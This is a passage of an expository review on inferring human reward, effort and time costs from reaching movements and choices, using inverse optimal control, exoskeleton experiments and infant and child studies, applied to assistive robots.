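If effort bothers Lena twice as much as it bothers other people, a and b both double, which has the same effect as doubling m. So we can infer only a ratio of reward to effort from her speed, as we could from Pavel's choices about the toys.

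A ratio is still useful for comparing targets. If Lena takes 0.303 seconds to reach one cup and 0.235 seconds to reach another at the same distance, the second is worth twice as much to her. Her dislike of effort cancels out if both her impatience and that dislike are the same for the two reaches.

Different combinations of impatience and reward can produce the same duration. Someone with γ = 2 and a reward of 659, for example, would also take 0.303 seconds. Reaches over a second distance could in principle distinguish the two explanations, but at 24 centimetres the predicted durations are 0.404 and 0.412 seconds, a difference of 8 milliseconds. The tablet that Zhang and colleagues used recorded the finger's position only every 10 milliseconds. Averaging many reaches could reveal the difference, but a small error in the formula could easily produce a difference of the same size.

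### Combining speed with choice

Choices and movement speed together can help to separate effort from impatience. In Rigoux and Guigon's simulations, a lower ratio of ρ to ε and heavier discounting both make a small, near reward more attractive than a large, distant one, but the lower ratio slows movement while heavier discounting speeds it up.

Rigoux and Guigon tested the link between speed and choice using data Stevens and colleagues published in 2005. Marmosets and tamarins, two kinds of small monkey, chose between one piece of food 35 centimetres away and three pieces at distances of up to 245 centimetres. Rigoux and Guigon used the average travel times at the shortest and longest distances to simulate 100 animals of each species. Each simulated animal's two travel times determined its ratio of ρ to ε and its discounting, and the model used these to calculate which food the animal would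 prefer.

The model predicted that tamarins would always prefer the larger reward and that marmosets would prefer it only when it was less than 210 centimetres away, and the real animals did the same. This is good evidence that one trade-off governs both how fast an animal moves and where it goes, although the data came from only four animals of each species and the modellers fitted the randomness of choice to these same choices. When marmosets only had to wait for food, they were willing to wait for the larger reward, so the discounting in the model is not general impatience.

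In *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making*, Cos (2017) fitted a reward scale of 25, an effort sensitivity of 0.61 and a discount to the average durations of 12 human arm movements. These values then predicted which movements people preferred.

Sometimes a slow movement reflects no preference. Zhang and colleagues studied 12 Chinese astronauts who reached for targets on a tablet before, during and after three to six months in orbit. In orbit they moved more slowly, even though they were told to be fast. A learner that fitted J(T) to their speed would infer that they cared less about the target or minded effort more. But a deliberately slowed reach should keep its symmetrical speed curve. The astronauts' speed instead peaked earlier in the movement, and they made more corrections near the end, as if the first push had been too weak.

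Zhang and colleagues conclude that the astronauts underestimated the mass of their own arms, but say that changes in muscles and reflexes may also have contributed. The shape of the movement therefore provided evidence of a mistake that researchers could not have detected from its duration alone.

### Pricing effort through choices

Another approach is to ask people directly which of two movements is more effortful. In *What makes a reach movement effortful?* (Morel, Ulbrich and Gail, 2017), participants tried two reaches while a robotic handle resisted them, then repeated whichever had felt easier, so an honest answer saved them work. The researchers adjusted the resistance of one reach until the participant found the two equally effortful. They also added waiting periods so that choosing a shorter reach did not end the trial sooner, which kept a preference for saving time from affecting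 the comparison.

Distance had no measurable effect on perceived effort when the duration stayed the same. People judged a 20-centimetre reach to be as effortful as a 12-centimetre one against the same force. Duration had a large effect, and a reach lasting 1.3 to 2 seconds against a force of 5 newtons felt as effortful as one lasting under 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons.

A second experiment measured how effort grows with force. Participants chose between two identical reaches in a row and a single reach against a stronger force. Two reaches against 9 newtons would feel like one against 18 if effort were proportional to force, or like one against about 12.7 if effort grew with the square of force. For two participants, the matching forces were 12 and 14 newtons. Across the group, the best-fitting exponent was 2, with a 95% interval from 1.56 to 2.48. This analysis assumes that two identical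 reaches are exactly twice as effortful as one. Without some assumption of that kind, researchers can use choices to rank movements but not to measure how much worse one is than another.

In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, Summerside and Ahmed (2021) measured effort in joules. They first recorded how much energy people used when reaching against different resistances. Twenty participants then chose between five minutes of easy reaching and a gamble. The gamble had a stated probability, between 53% and 95%, of leading to five minutes of harder reaching. Otherwise, the participant sat quietly for five minutes.

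On average, people's dislike of effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the energy, with an exponent of 1.04 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.21). A model that squared the energy did much worse. But participants differed greatly. For 13 of the 20, a personal exponent described the choices better than simple proportionality, and this exponent was above 1 for eight of them and below 1 for five, so a robot that used the group's effort cost would misjudge many individuals.

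Each person's own energy use predicted their choices slightly less well than the group average did. This may only be because individual breathing measurements are noisy, but it doesn't support the idea that people base their choices on their own energy use.

One exponent applies to force and the other to energy, so they do not directly contradict each other. They would agree if energy use rose with the square of force, but measurements with weights on the hand suggest that it rises more slowly. Perhaps people judge a single reach by how hard they have to push, and five minutes of reaching by how much it tires them, though neither experiment tested this.

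### Adding mass to the hand

Those measurements come from *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* (Bruening, Courter and colleagues, 2024). Eight people made 10-centimetre reaches at set speeds, with up to 9.1 kilograms added at the hand, while the researchers measured their breathing. Very fast and very slow reaches both used a lot of energy, the slow ones because the body burns fuel the whole time. The duration that used the least energy rose from 0.66 seconds with no added mass to 0.83 seconds with the heaviest load.

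In a second experiment, participants chose their own speed. Added mass slowed them by about as much as the energy measurements predicted, but their movements always took longer than the duration that used the least energy.

| Added mass | Chosen duration | Duration that uses least energy | Duration with the best net reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.780 s | 0.663 s | 0.783 s |
| 1.36 kg | 0.843 s | 0.708 s | 0.838 s |
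| 2.27 kg | 0.867 s | 0.729 s | 0.865 s |
| 3.64 kg | 0.904 s | 0.756 s | 0.900 s |

The last column comes from a model in which people maximise their net reward per second. The model multiplies the reward for hitting the target by the chance of hitting it, subtracts the energy used, and divides by the total time, including reaction time. Slower reaches are more accurate, which explains why people took longer than they would if only energy mattered.

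Bruening and colleagues fitted a single parameter, the reward, to the durations people chose, and got 57 joules. They used that value to predict durations in a third experiment, which had a smaller target. As mass increased, the predicted durations rose from 0.88 to 0.99 seconds, and the measured ones rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Added mass also slowed people down in a fourth experiment, where accuracy hardly mattered, so the need to keep a heavier hand on target does not fully explain the slowing.

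These results show a flaw in the J(T) formula. It multiplies all effort by mass, so the duration with the least effort is 1.09 seconds whatever the load. The measured minimum shifts with the load because part of the energy keeps the body running and does not grow with the mass at the hand. So with a realistic model of energy use, the best duration does not depend on α/m alone.

The scale of the reward is still as arbitrary as it was for Pavel, though. It is 57 joules only because one unit of cost in the model is defined as one joule.

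### Weights that change during the reach

The experiments so far test one or two costs at a time. Inverse reinforcement learning can start with a longer list and estimate a weight for each cost. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) use seven candidate costs, including energy, torque, torque change and joint acceleration. They let the weights change during the movement, since a person may have different priorities at the start and end of a reach.

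Their method applies the Boltzmann model to whole movements. It starts with small, equal weights and computes the optimal movement under them. It then changes the weights to make the recorded human movement more probable and recomputes the optimal movement. If the new movement is closer to the person's joint angles and speeds, the method keeps the change; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. The method is called "minimal observation" because it needs few example movements.

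The data were recordings of people reaching from five starting postures to a vertical bar. This first study used two people, one to fit the weights and one to test them. The table gives the average error in predicted joint angles.

| Movements | One set of weights | Six sets in sequence | Eight sets in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for fitting | 10.4° | 6.4° | 5.6° |
| New movements, same person | 10.9° | 7.7° | 7.0° |
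| Second person | 11.5° | 7.9° | 8.2° |

Letting the weights change clearly helped, even for a second person whose movements the method had not seen. Going from six sets of weights to eight improved the fit for the first person but not the prediction for the second, so the extra weights were probably capturing the first person's habits.

The 2026 follow-up by Mehrdad and colleagues covered 15 people. One version fitted separate weights for each person and posture, and its average error was 9.6°, compared with 15.4° for an earlier analysis with constant weights. Another version used a single sequence of weights for everyone. The paper reports that this version reduced the error by 27%, but the version's results for the five postures average about 12.5°, a reduction of only about 20%. That error is still lower than in the earlier analysis, even though the earlier analysis fitted each person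 separately.

These fits assume the goal instead of inferring it. They require the hand to reach the bar in the recorded time, so they contain no reward that could be traded against effort. They can show how jerky or forceful a person is willing to be in reaching the bar, but not how much the person wants to reach it.

The weights may also be unreliable. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) reviews a popular shortcut that looks for weights under which the recorded movement comes closest to meeting the mathematical conditions for being optimal. It never computes the movement that would be optimal under those weights. Even a tiny amount of measurement noise can make the shortcut return completely different weights. Many papers that used it never checked whether their weights would reproduce the movement.

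The safer method is to try a set of weights, compute the best movement, compare it with the recording and repeat, but this is slow. Bečanović and colleagues combine these steps into a single calculation. In tests on simulated reaches, it gave equivalent results about 15 times as fast and coped with very large amounts of noise. But resistance to noise does not help if the list of candidate costs is incomplete.

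### Whether a good fit shows that the cost is real

Berret and colleagues published the reaching data in 2011 and concluded that energy use was a dominant cost. Using the same data, Mehrdad and colleagues find that joint acceleration dominates and energy hardly matters. They suggest that the errors in the earlier fit were so large that many combinations of costs would have fitted about equally badly. Their own fit has errors of 10 to 12 degrees, so the same doubt applies to their conclusion, though less strongly.

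A smaller error would not show that people minimise the fitted cost. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* that any behaviour is optimal for at least one cost, a penalty for deviating from that behaviour. Weights that change often enough come close to such a penalty, because they can describe the movement moment by moment. The 2026 study fitted a new set of weights for every two recorded samples. In its favour, one sequence of weights worked for 15 people and five postures, which a description of one movement could not do. However, the fitting used data from every person and posture.

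Accurate predictions do not show that a model's fitted reward is what the target was worth to people. Bruening and colleagues also tried a version of their model that discounts the reward for time but not the effort. It predicted the third experiment with a typical error of 35 milliseconds, nearly as good as the main model's 29 milliseconds, but its fitted reward was −94, which would mean that people disliked hitting the target. The data do show that time matters, because a version with no cost of time was off by about 200 milliseconds. The exoskeleton experiment in the next section estimates the cost of time.

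A stricter test is to infer a cost from behaviour in one task and use it, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. Berniker and colleagues did this with eight people. A dot representing a heavy object crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds, and participants pushed or pulled a handle to steer it up or down towards a target. They earned points for accuracy under rules that never changed. The researchers fitted seven numbers to each person's behaviour in the plain version of the task, mostly weights on the handle force, how fast that force changed, and the dot's position and speed. Then they added a "cliff" across the middle of the screen, below which a strong force dragged the dot down. Later they also added random disturbances.

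The fitted costs predicted the general pattern of movement. As the disturbances grew, both the actual and predicted paths moved further from the cliff, and the correlation between them was at least 0.88 in every version of the task. The model was much less accurate on the details. The researchers compared its predictions with each of the eight people's movements on four measures, such as peak force and average distance from the cliff, making 32 comparisons per version. The differences were significant in 19 comparisons in the plain task, 25 with the cliff, 29 with small disturbances and 27 with large ones.

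Statistical significance alone overstates the problem, because the tests compared up to 200 real trials with 5,000 simulated ones and would have detected even small differences. But some of the differences were large. With small disturbances, the model kept the dot an average of 5.3 centimetres above the cliff, compared with 3.7 centimetres for people. Nineteen of the failures were on the same task that supplied the data for fitting.

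Berniker and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor rule out a constant sense of effort. People may have such a cost in a form the model could not express, since it used only squared terms. Alternatively, they may have needed more practice, or their costs may change from task to task. The study best supports the first explanation, since the model already fell short in the plain task.

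A cost that fits the movement is enough to predict where a hand is going, but a robot that subtracts a person's effort also needs to know what each term stands for. Suppose Lena moves a full cup of coffee slowly and smoothly so that it doesn't spill. A penalty on acceleration would fit her movement well, but if the robot discards that penalty as her effort cost, it will spill the coffee.

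## An exoskeleton experiment: paying effort to save time

Most of the effort costs in the previous section fall as a movement slows down, so something else must stop Lena from taking all evening to reach her cup. One hypothesis is that time has a cost of its own. On this view, a person who moves a distance A chooses the duration T that minimises

L(A, T) + G(T)

where L is the effort cost and G is the time cost. A slower reach lowers L and raises G. The J(T) formula also penalised delay, but it needed a figure for the reward. G does not, which suits tasks such as pointing at a light, where nobody knows what success is worth to the person.

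A time cost estimated from people's speeds will naturally fit those speeds. In *The value of time in the invigoration of human movements*, Verdel, Bruneau and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test. They estimated G while people moved freely, then used a robotic exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the arm, to change how much effort it took to hurry.

### Working back from duration to the cost of time

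The estimate relies on a form of inverse optimal control, which Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018), in *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, applied to 38 people. They assumed a formula for effort and recorded how long each person took to turn an outstretched arm through ten angles, from 5° to 95°, at a comfortable pace. For each angle, they calculated how much effort the person would have saved by taking slightly longer. At the best duration, this saving equals the penalty for the extra time, so the calculation gives the time penalty at that duration. Adding up these penalties gives G.

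Suppose that Lena's effort is A²/(1000·T³), the squared-force measure from the previous section on an arbitrary scale, and that she takes 0.91 seconds to turn her arm through 35°. Taking 0.1 seconds longer would save her 0.44 units of effort, but she doesn't do it, so avoiding that delay must be worth at least 0.44 units to her. Moving 0.1 seconds faster would take 0.68 more units, and she doesn't do that either, so saving a tenth of a second is worth at most 0.68 units to her. Repeating the comparison with smaller steps narrows the value of her time to about 5.4 units of effort per second.

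The table repeats the calculation for other angles, using the study's average durations of about 0.63 seconds plus 0.008 seconds per degree.

| Angle | Preferred duration | Effort | Price of time, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.67 s | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 35° | 0.91 s | 1.63 | 5.36 |
| 75° | 1.23 s | 3.02 | 7.37 |
| 95° | 1.39 s | 3.36 | 7.25 |

The price rises steeply, levels off and starts to fall, so G is S-shaped. Berret and colleagues found the same shape with a fuller effort formula, which adds up squared torque and a small penalty on jerk. They described it with the curve

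G(T) = α − α/(1 + (T/δ)^β)

Here α is the upper limit of the time penalty G, δ is the duration at which G reaches half of α, and β sets how steeply G climbs. For one participant, α was 45.1, δ was 0.91 seconds and β was 6.09. G therefore rose by about 1 unit over the first half second of a reach, about 42 over the next full second, and only 2 over the second after that. The last figure is an extrapolation, because ordinary reaches don't last that long.

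The S shape is weak evidence about how people value time because, in Lena's case, it follows from the effort formula and the straight-line relation between angle and duration. Any such line gives a value per second that peaks at twice the fixed part of the duration, here 1.26 seconds.

The scale of G is as arbitrary as the value of Pavel's toys, because doubling the effort formula simply doubles the inferred time cost.

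Even the sign of the time cost depends on the effort formula, because G accounts for whatever the effort term doesn't explain. If L were measured energy, the method would give the misleading result that participants in Bruening and colleagues' study liked taking longer, since they chose slower reaches than the ones that used the least energy. The participants slowed down partly for accuracy, which this two-part model ignores.

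### Fast movers and slow movers

The 38 participants' average speeds ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second. These differences were fairly stable. Seventeen people repeated the task on other days, and 72% of the variation in vigour (how little extra time a person takes to cover extra distance) was between individuals. Moving faster did not shorten the session, because every block of 20 movements lasted about 75 seconds.

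Speed alone does not show how much a person values time. If two people reach equally fast, the model infers a higher time cost for the one with the heavier arm, because that person needs more effort to match the other's speed. Participants whose arms had more inertia tended to have a higher α. But this link disappeared when Berret and colleagues used an effort formula that ignores inertia, and they attribute it mainly to the modelling. An error in a person's modelled effort cost therefore leads to an error in the estimate of how much that person minds delay.

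The link with boredom was more robust. Participants filled in a questionnaire with items such as "Time always seems to be passing slowly", and their scores explained 24% of the variation in β. People who bore easily had steeper time costs under every effort formula the researchers tried. The p-value was 0.002, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tested about a dozen links. Impulsiveness did not explain a significant share of the variation. About three quarters of the variation in β remains unexplained, so a robot could not rely on a personality test instead of observing a user's movements.

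### Racing a machine

Verdel and colleagues had 12 people point up and down at lights on a screen by bending and straightening one elbow inside the exoskeleton. In a baseline session, the machine cancelled its own weight and friction as far as possible, and participants moved at their preferred pace over four distances. The researchers recorded each person's preferred durations and maximum force, then estimated a single time cost for the average participant.

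In the second session, the exoskeleton carried each participant's forearm smoothly to the target, through either 17.5° or 35°, in 100%, 200%, 400% or 600% of that person's preferred duration. Participants could overtake it at any time, but once they were about one degree ahead, it stopped assisting and resisted them. The resistance grew the more their speed exceeded the exoskeleton's planned speed, and the researchers scaled it to each person's strength.

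To hurry on the way up, a participant had to lift both the forearm and the machine against this resistance. On the way down, the weight of a relaxed forearm was enough to overtake the machine, so hurrying took no effort. In both directions the machine took over near the end and always hit the target, so participants did not need to slow down for accuracy.

The researchers compared the time-effort model with two simpler strategies.

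| Strategy | Duration | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise time cost plus effort cost | between the person's usual duration and the machine's | push harder as the machine gets slower | relax and let gravity do the work |
| Follow the machine | the machine's | rest | hold the arm back |
| Keep the usual pace | the baseline duration | push as hard as necessary | push as hard as necessary |

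When the machine was slower than they were, participants overtook it in both directions but did not return to their usual pace. They took longer as the machine got slower, and upward movements were slower overall than downward ones.

Participants also pushed harder on upward movements as the machine got slower. With the slowest assistance over 35°, they did 7.05 joules of work per movement on average, about five times the work needed to lift the forearm without the machine. Keeping their usual pace would have required about 12 joules. The reported rates of work imply that this movement normally took about 1.2 seconds and now took roughly 1.6, whereas a participant who rested would have waited about 7 seconds. So people did about 7 joules of work to save more than five seconds, but would not do another 5 joules to save the last half second. Like Lena's two alternatives, these choices set a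 lower and an upper limit on how much work a saved second was worth to them.

In downward movements, participants evidently let their arms drop. The force on the machine stayed the same at every machine speed and averaged 8.59% of participants' maximum, close to the 8.62% that the weight of the forearm and hand alone would produce. Over the short distance, the work was also close to what the forearm's weight would do (0.68 joules against an expected 0.71), but over the long distance it was a fifth lower than expected (1.14 joules against 1.42).

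The time-effort model predicted force and work better than either alternative model in both directions. If people had followed the machine, their forces would have been in the opposite direction to those measured. Keeping their usual pace would have taken more force and work than they were willing to supply. The time-effort model also predicted duration most accurately, except for short downward movements, where its predictions were slightly longer than the durations people chose. Verdel and colleagues suggest that brief mechanical effects in the exoskeleton matter more in short movements.

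### How far the result separates time from effort

Like Pavel's trolley, the exoskeleton changes the effort but not the target. The researchers also kept the time cost unchanged from the baseline session, so the model could have failed the test, but it mostly succeeded.

The downward movements matter as much as the upward ones. A learner given only the upward movements might infer that people enjoy exertion or dislike staying still. But the same people went limp when gravity would move them quickly anyway, which suggests that they pushed upwards to save time.

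Berret, Conessa and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements*, call time costs an ad hoc solution and instead derive movement duration from effort and noise in the muscle commands. Part of this noise grows with the strength of the command, which makes fast movements inaccurate. The rest is constant and builds up over time, so a very slow movement planned in advance also ends up off target. The best duration lies between these extremes. In the exoskeleton experiment, noise could not make anyone miss, yet people still worked hard to finish sooner. Noise alone therefore seems unable to explain their hurry, unless they were planning out of habit as if they might miss.

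The effort formula is still an assumption. For the exoskeleton, Verdel and colleagues used the squared rate of change of torque, which counts a steady push as no effort once it has started, however hard it is. But participants in Morel and colleagues' experiment judged longer pushes more effortful. Mehrdad and colleagues' fits partly support the formula, since they gave weight to torque change as well as to acceleration. Because the same formula was used both to estimate G and to predict the new movements, the good predictions are evidence for the formula and G together, and weaker evidence for either one alone.

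The predictions also depend on extrapolation. The baseline movements lasted no more than about 1.2 seconds on average, so the cost of a slower movement came from extending the fitted curve. A later study shows that short movements reveal little about the curve at longer durations. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) fitted a slightly more flexible version of the curve to wrist movements. The fitted upper limit on the cost of time was about 4 for the faster half of their participants and about 10 million for the slower half, even though the slower half had a lower cost of time at the durations they actually chose.

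The sample of twelve people is also small. The differences between conditions were mostly large, and every participant saved time going up, so the main finding probably does not depend on a few unusual people. The researchers report a statistical power of at least 0.93, but they calculated it from the observed effects, so it is not extra evidence.

### Whether a person's time cost stays the same

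The 2026 study repeated the basic test with 20 people. It estimated the average participant's time cost without resistance and used that estimate to predict movements against two levels of resistance. People who were fast without resistance tended to be fast with it, and differences between individuals accounted for 81% of the variation in vigour.

The researchers then joined the participants in pairs through a virtual elastic band, telling them only that a robot would assist them. Only one of the 20 realised a person was at the other end. Without resistance, both partners moved faster than either had alone. After the researchers disconnected them, the slower partners kept most of their new speed over another 100 movements and were no longer significantly slower than the others. A learner that had estimated their time cost beforehand would have predicted these movements badly.

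Something must have changed for the slower partners, but their speed does not show what. They may have begun to mind delay more or effort less, or they may have discovered that a faster movement was comfortable. Verdel and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate people's sensitivity to time, effort and accuracy using only their behaviour.

### What a robot should do with the time cost

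If a robot fetches Lena's cup, it can ignore her effort penalty, but she still has to wait. How much of her time penalty the robot should keep depends on where that penalty comes from. The 2018 study lists several possible sources, including the delay of a reward, the strain of holding up an arm and the attention that a slow movement demands. Of these, only the delay would still matter to Lena if she sat in a chair while the robot worked.

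The exoskeleton experiment gives some reason to think that people want to avoid waiting itself. A participant who rested on the way up did not have to hold up an arm or control a slow movement, yet people still put in effort to finish sooner. But the task offered no explicit reward, so the researchers could not vary its size to see whether the value people placed on time changed with it. Participants who moved faster could also leave the laboratory earlier, which gave them a reason to hurry unrelated to reaching the light.

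Designers often make assistive robots slow for safety, but Verdel and colleagues warn that users may fight a slow robot or refuse to wear it. A robot that counted only the effort it saved them would not predict this. Lena's robot can probably be slower than an exoskeleton, because she can read while she waits for her coffee.

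## How people infer cost and reward when they watch others act

The movement studies used breathing measurements and a motorised exoskeleton to separate what people wanted from the effort of getting it. In everyday life, people make rougher judgments of the same kind without equipment. A neighbour who sees Marta stop at the corner shop may guess that she would enjoy the bakery's bread but dislikes the hill.

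Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people assume, from early infancy, that others act to maximise reward minus cost. An observer who assumes this can infer both the reward and the cost from an action. The theory is "naïve" because it describes everyday thinking about decisions, which may differ from how people really decide.

### Inferring costs and rewards from a path

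In the formal model, rewards belong to states of the world, such as having a package, and costs belong to actions, such as taking a step. The utility of a plan is

U(plan) = R(final state) − the sum of C(action) over all its steps

The observer assumes that people choose between plans as in the Boltzmann model, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

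The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those costs and rewards would have acted this way. The second is what the observer believed beforehand, for example that long walks are more tiring than short ones.

Suppose Nora is walking across a field to a hut, and a strip of mud lies in her way. She could cross it in 4 steps, but she takes 7 steps around it on grass. The next day a fallen tree makes the way around 9 steps long, and she walks through the mud. If she always takes the route with the lower total cost, the cost of a step in mud is between 1.75 and 2.25 times that of a step on grass. Both routes end at the hut, so an observer can work this out without knowing how much she wants to get there.

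Now suppose she passes two packages. Fetching the first takes 2 extra steps on grass, at a cost of 2, and fetching the second takes 4 extra steps in mud, at a cost of 8. The observer initially thinks each package could be worth from 0 to 10 grass steps to her, with an average of 5. The last column of the table allows for mistakes (β = 1) and compares possible values of 9 and 3.

| What Nora does | Possible values if she makes no mistakes | Average | Evidence if she sometimes errs |
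|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the package on the grass | 2 to 10 | 6 | 1.4 to 1 in favour of 9 |
| Fetches the package in the mud | 8 to 10 | 9 | 109 to 1 in favour of 9 |
| Leaves the package on the grass | 0 to 2 | 1 | 295 to 1 in favour of 3 |
| Leaves the package in the mud | 0 to 8 | 4 | 3.7 to 1 in favour of 3 |

An observer learns little about how much Nora values the nearby package when she fetches it, but can infer that she wants the second package badly if she detours through mud to get it. A refusal is more informative when the package is easy to reach. If she leaves the nearby package, she must not want it much, but if she leaves the one in the mud, she may not want it at all, or just not enough to wade for it.

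The same reasoning works for costs when the observer knows the reward. The observer infers that an action is easy for someone who does it for a small reward and hard for someone who passes up a large one. The paid parcel revealed Pavel's effort cost in this way.

An action that looks costly is good evidence of a high reward only if the person expected it to be costly. If Nora wades through mud to reach something, she may enjoy wading, or may have thought the mud was shallower than it was. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be rewarding in itself. They suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations when that doesn't account for what someone did.

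To test the model, the researchers showed adults many maps similar to Nora's field. On each map, a figure crossed different kinds of terrain and could collect packages on the way. In one example, the model inferred from the figure's path that blue terrain was easier to cross than pink and that a white package was worth more than an orange one. An earlier paper, also called *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that the model fitted people's judgments of costs and rewards better than simple models of goal inference. Outperforming those models is fairly easy, because a model that infers only a goal cannot represent that one person minds mud more than another.

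### Ten-month-old infants

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason this way from infancy. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, they examined whether 80 infants could infer what someone wants from how much effort the person makes.

The infants watched animations of a circle that could approach either of two other characters, here called the square and the triangle. To reach the square, the circle jumped over a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped over the medium barrier but refused a high one. The circle therefore approached the two characters equally often, and refused equally often for each. But it would cross the medium barrier only for the triangle, which is enough to rank the triangle's reward above the square's.

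In the test, both characters stood at the same distance from the circle with nothing in the way, and the circle went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so if they had inferred that the circle preferred the triangle, they should have looked longer when it went to the square.

| Obstacle | Infants | Average looking time when the circle chose the less valued character | When it chose the more valued one |
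|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Each later experiment ruled out a simpler explanation for the earlier results. Higher barriers required longer and faster jumps, so the infants in the first experiment might have responded to distance or speed. The second experiment used ramps, which controlled for both. But a steep ramp, like a high barrier, takes the circle higher, so the third experiment used gaps that required jumps of equal height. The effect was moderate in each experiment and clear when all three were combined, with a p-value below 0.001.

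The third experiment has a weakness as a test of effort. To show the infants what the gaps were, the researchers first let a ball roll over the edge and shatter, so the infants may have seen a wide gap as dangerous rather than tiring. This objection does not apply to the barriers and ramps.

Liu and colleagues compared several computational models and found that only one with general concepts of cost and reward could explain both their own results and those of earlier studies. They leave open whether infants think of cost as a feeling of exertion or as physical force. The infants could not yet jump or climb like the circle, so they had no direct experience of how tiring those actions are. The results show that infants can rank two rewards, but not whether they can judge how much the rewards differ.

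Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an older experiment that is closer to the problem of a robot copying a person. Infants watched an adult use their head to switch on a light-up toy, and were more likely to copy this when the adult's hands were free than when they were occupied. An adult with free hands presumably has a reason to use their head, while one with occupied hands may have no choice. In the second case, the infants seem to have attributed the head touch to the adult's limitation and seen no need to copy it.

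### Children judging preferences and abilities

Older children can answer questions, which gives more direct evidence than looking times. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014) showed five- and six-year-olds a puppet, Ernie, with a short box and a tall one. The experimenter explained that climbing the tall box made Ernie tired. Ernie took a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on the short box, but he took the watermelon from the short box when the banana was on the tall one.

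Ernie chose each fruit once, so a child who only counted choices would have to guess which he preferred. Of 16 children, 12 picked the banana, the fruit he chose when both were equally easy to reach. In a control condition, the fruit lay on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie did not have to climb, and only 7 of 16 picked the corresponding fruit. If 16 children guessed at random, at least 12 would be right about 4% of the time, so the first result is not very strong evidence by itself.

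The second experiment tested whether children could infer a puppet's ability from its choices. Children learned that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers and that Grover liked both equally. With a cookie on the tall box and a cracker on the short one, both puppets took the cracker. The experimenter then asked which puppet could not climb. Grover had no reason to climb, but Cookie Monster gave up a treat he preferred, so the tall box was probably too hard for him. Twelve of 16 children chose Cookie Monster, and 13 of 16 answered correctly in a version where Grover had the strong preference instead. Random guessing would produce at least 25 correct answers out of 32 about 0.1% of the time.

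In another experiment, 16 children had to place two treats on the boxes to find out whether a puppet could climb. Fourteen put the puppet's favourite on the tall box. This is the right test, because a puppet whose favourite is on the short box will take it whether or not it can climb. The children's placement would therefore reveal the puppet's effort cost, much as Pavel's trolley did.

Children also consider cost when they judge whether someone is kind. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), two-year-olds watched two puppets play with a musical toy. One made it work on the first try, while the other needed several. The children preferred the competent puppet and judged it nicer. In another experiment, a parent asked for help with the toy and both puppets refused. The children still preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the other one nicer. Helping would have been easy for the competent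 puppet, so its refusal suggested that it did not want to help. The other puppet might have refused because it found the toy hard to use.

Later studies give less clear evidence of what young children understand about the effort that help saves. The preference reported in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) has two possible explanations. Toddlers may value help that saves more effort, or they may infer that someone who attempts a harder task wants the result more. In an experiment in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025), infants did not expect a helper to choose the action that would save the other agent more effort. So infants may be able to use someone's effort to infer what that person wants without expecting others to try to reduce that effort.

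Infants do not always expect others to favour efficient behaviour. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023), infants expected a character that had only watched two others to follow the efficient one. If the character had copied both routes, infants expected it to follow the inefficient character. The researchers suggest that copying an unnecessary detour is a sign of a social bond. The extra effort would then serve a goal that a learner considering only the destination would miss.

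### Whether these judgments are correct

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people think others act, and that standard utility theory often fails to predict real economic choices. They compare people's assumptions about how others act to everyday ideas about physics, which are wrong in many ways but good enough for catching a ball. They argue that judgments about cost and reward are also usually right in familiar situations.

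The experiments on infants, children and adults cannot show whether observers' inferences are correct, because puppets and animated shapes have no real preferences. When 12 of 16 children say that Ernie likes bananas best, their answer matches the model's, but it cannot be checked against what Ernie actually likes. A robot designer who copied this reasoning would have a good model of an observer, but it might still be a poor model of Pavel.

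Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, used artificial agents whose dislike of effort the researchers had set in advance. Participants first made their own choices between rewards that required different amounts of effort, then predicted an agent's choices, and finally made choices of their own again. Other versions of the task used delay or risk in place of effort. The researchers described the utility of an effortful option as

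R − α·E/(1 − E)

where E is the force required as a fraction of the person's maximum and α is how much the person minds effort. With α at 1, using half of one's strength costs 1 unit, using 80% costs 4 and using 90% costs 9.

As predicted, people in the experiments overestimated how similar others were to themselves, and their own attitudes moved towards those of the agent they had observed. The first bias can distort estimates of laziness. In simulations, a learner with prior expectations about others stopped raising its estimate of α when the observed agent was extremely lazy. It lowered its estimate of β, treating the unexpected refusals partly as random errors.

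The second bias, a human counterpart of inherited laziness, is that people who observed a lazy agent became lazier themselves. Devaine and Daunizeau argue that this can be sensible, because people are unsure how much effort is worth making and can learn from other people's choices. The argument is much weaker for Pavel's robot, because it can't learn anything about its own battery from Pavel's reluctance to carry a toy.

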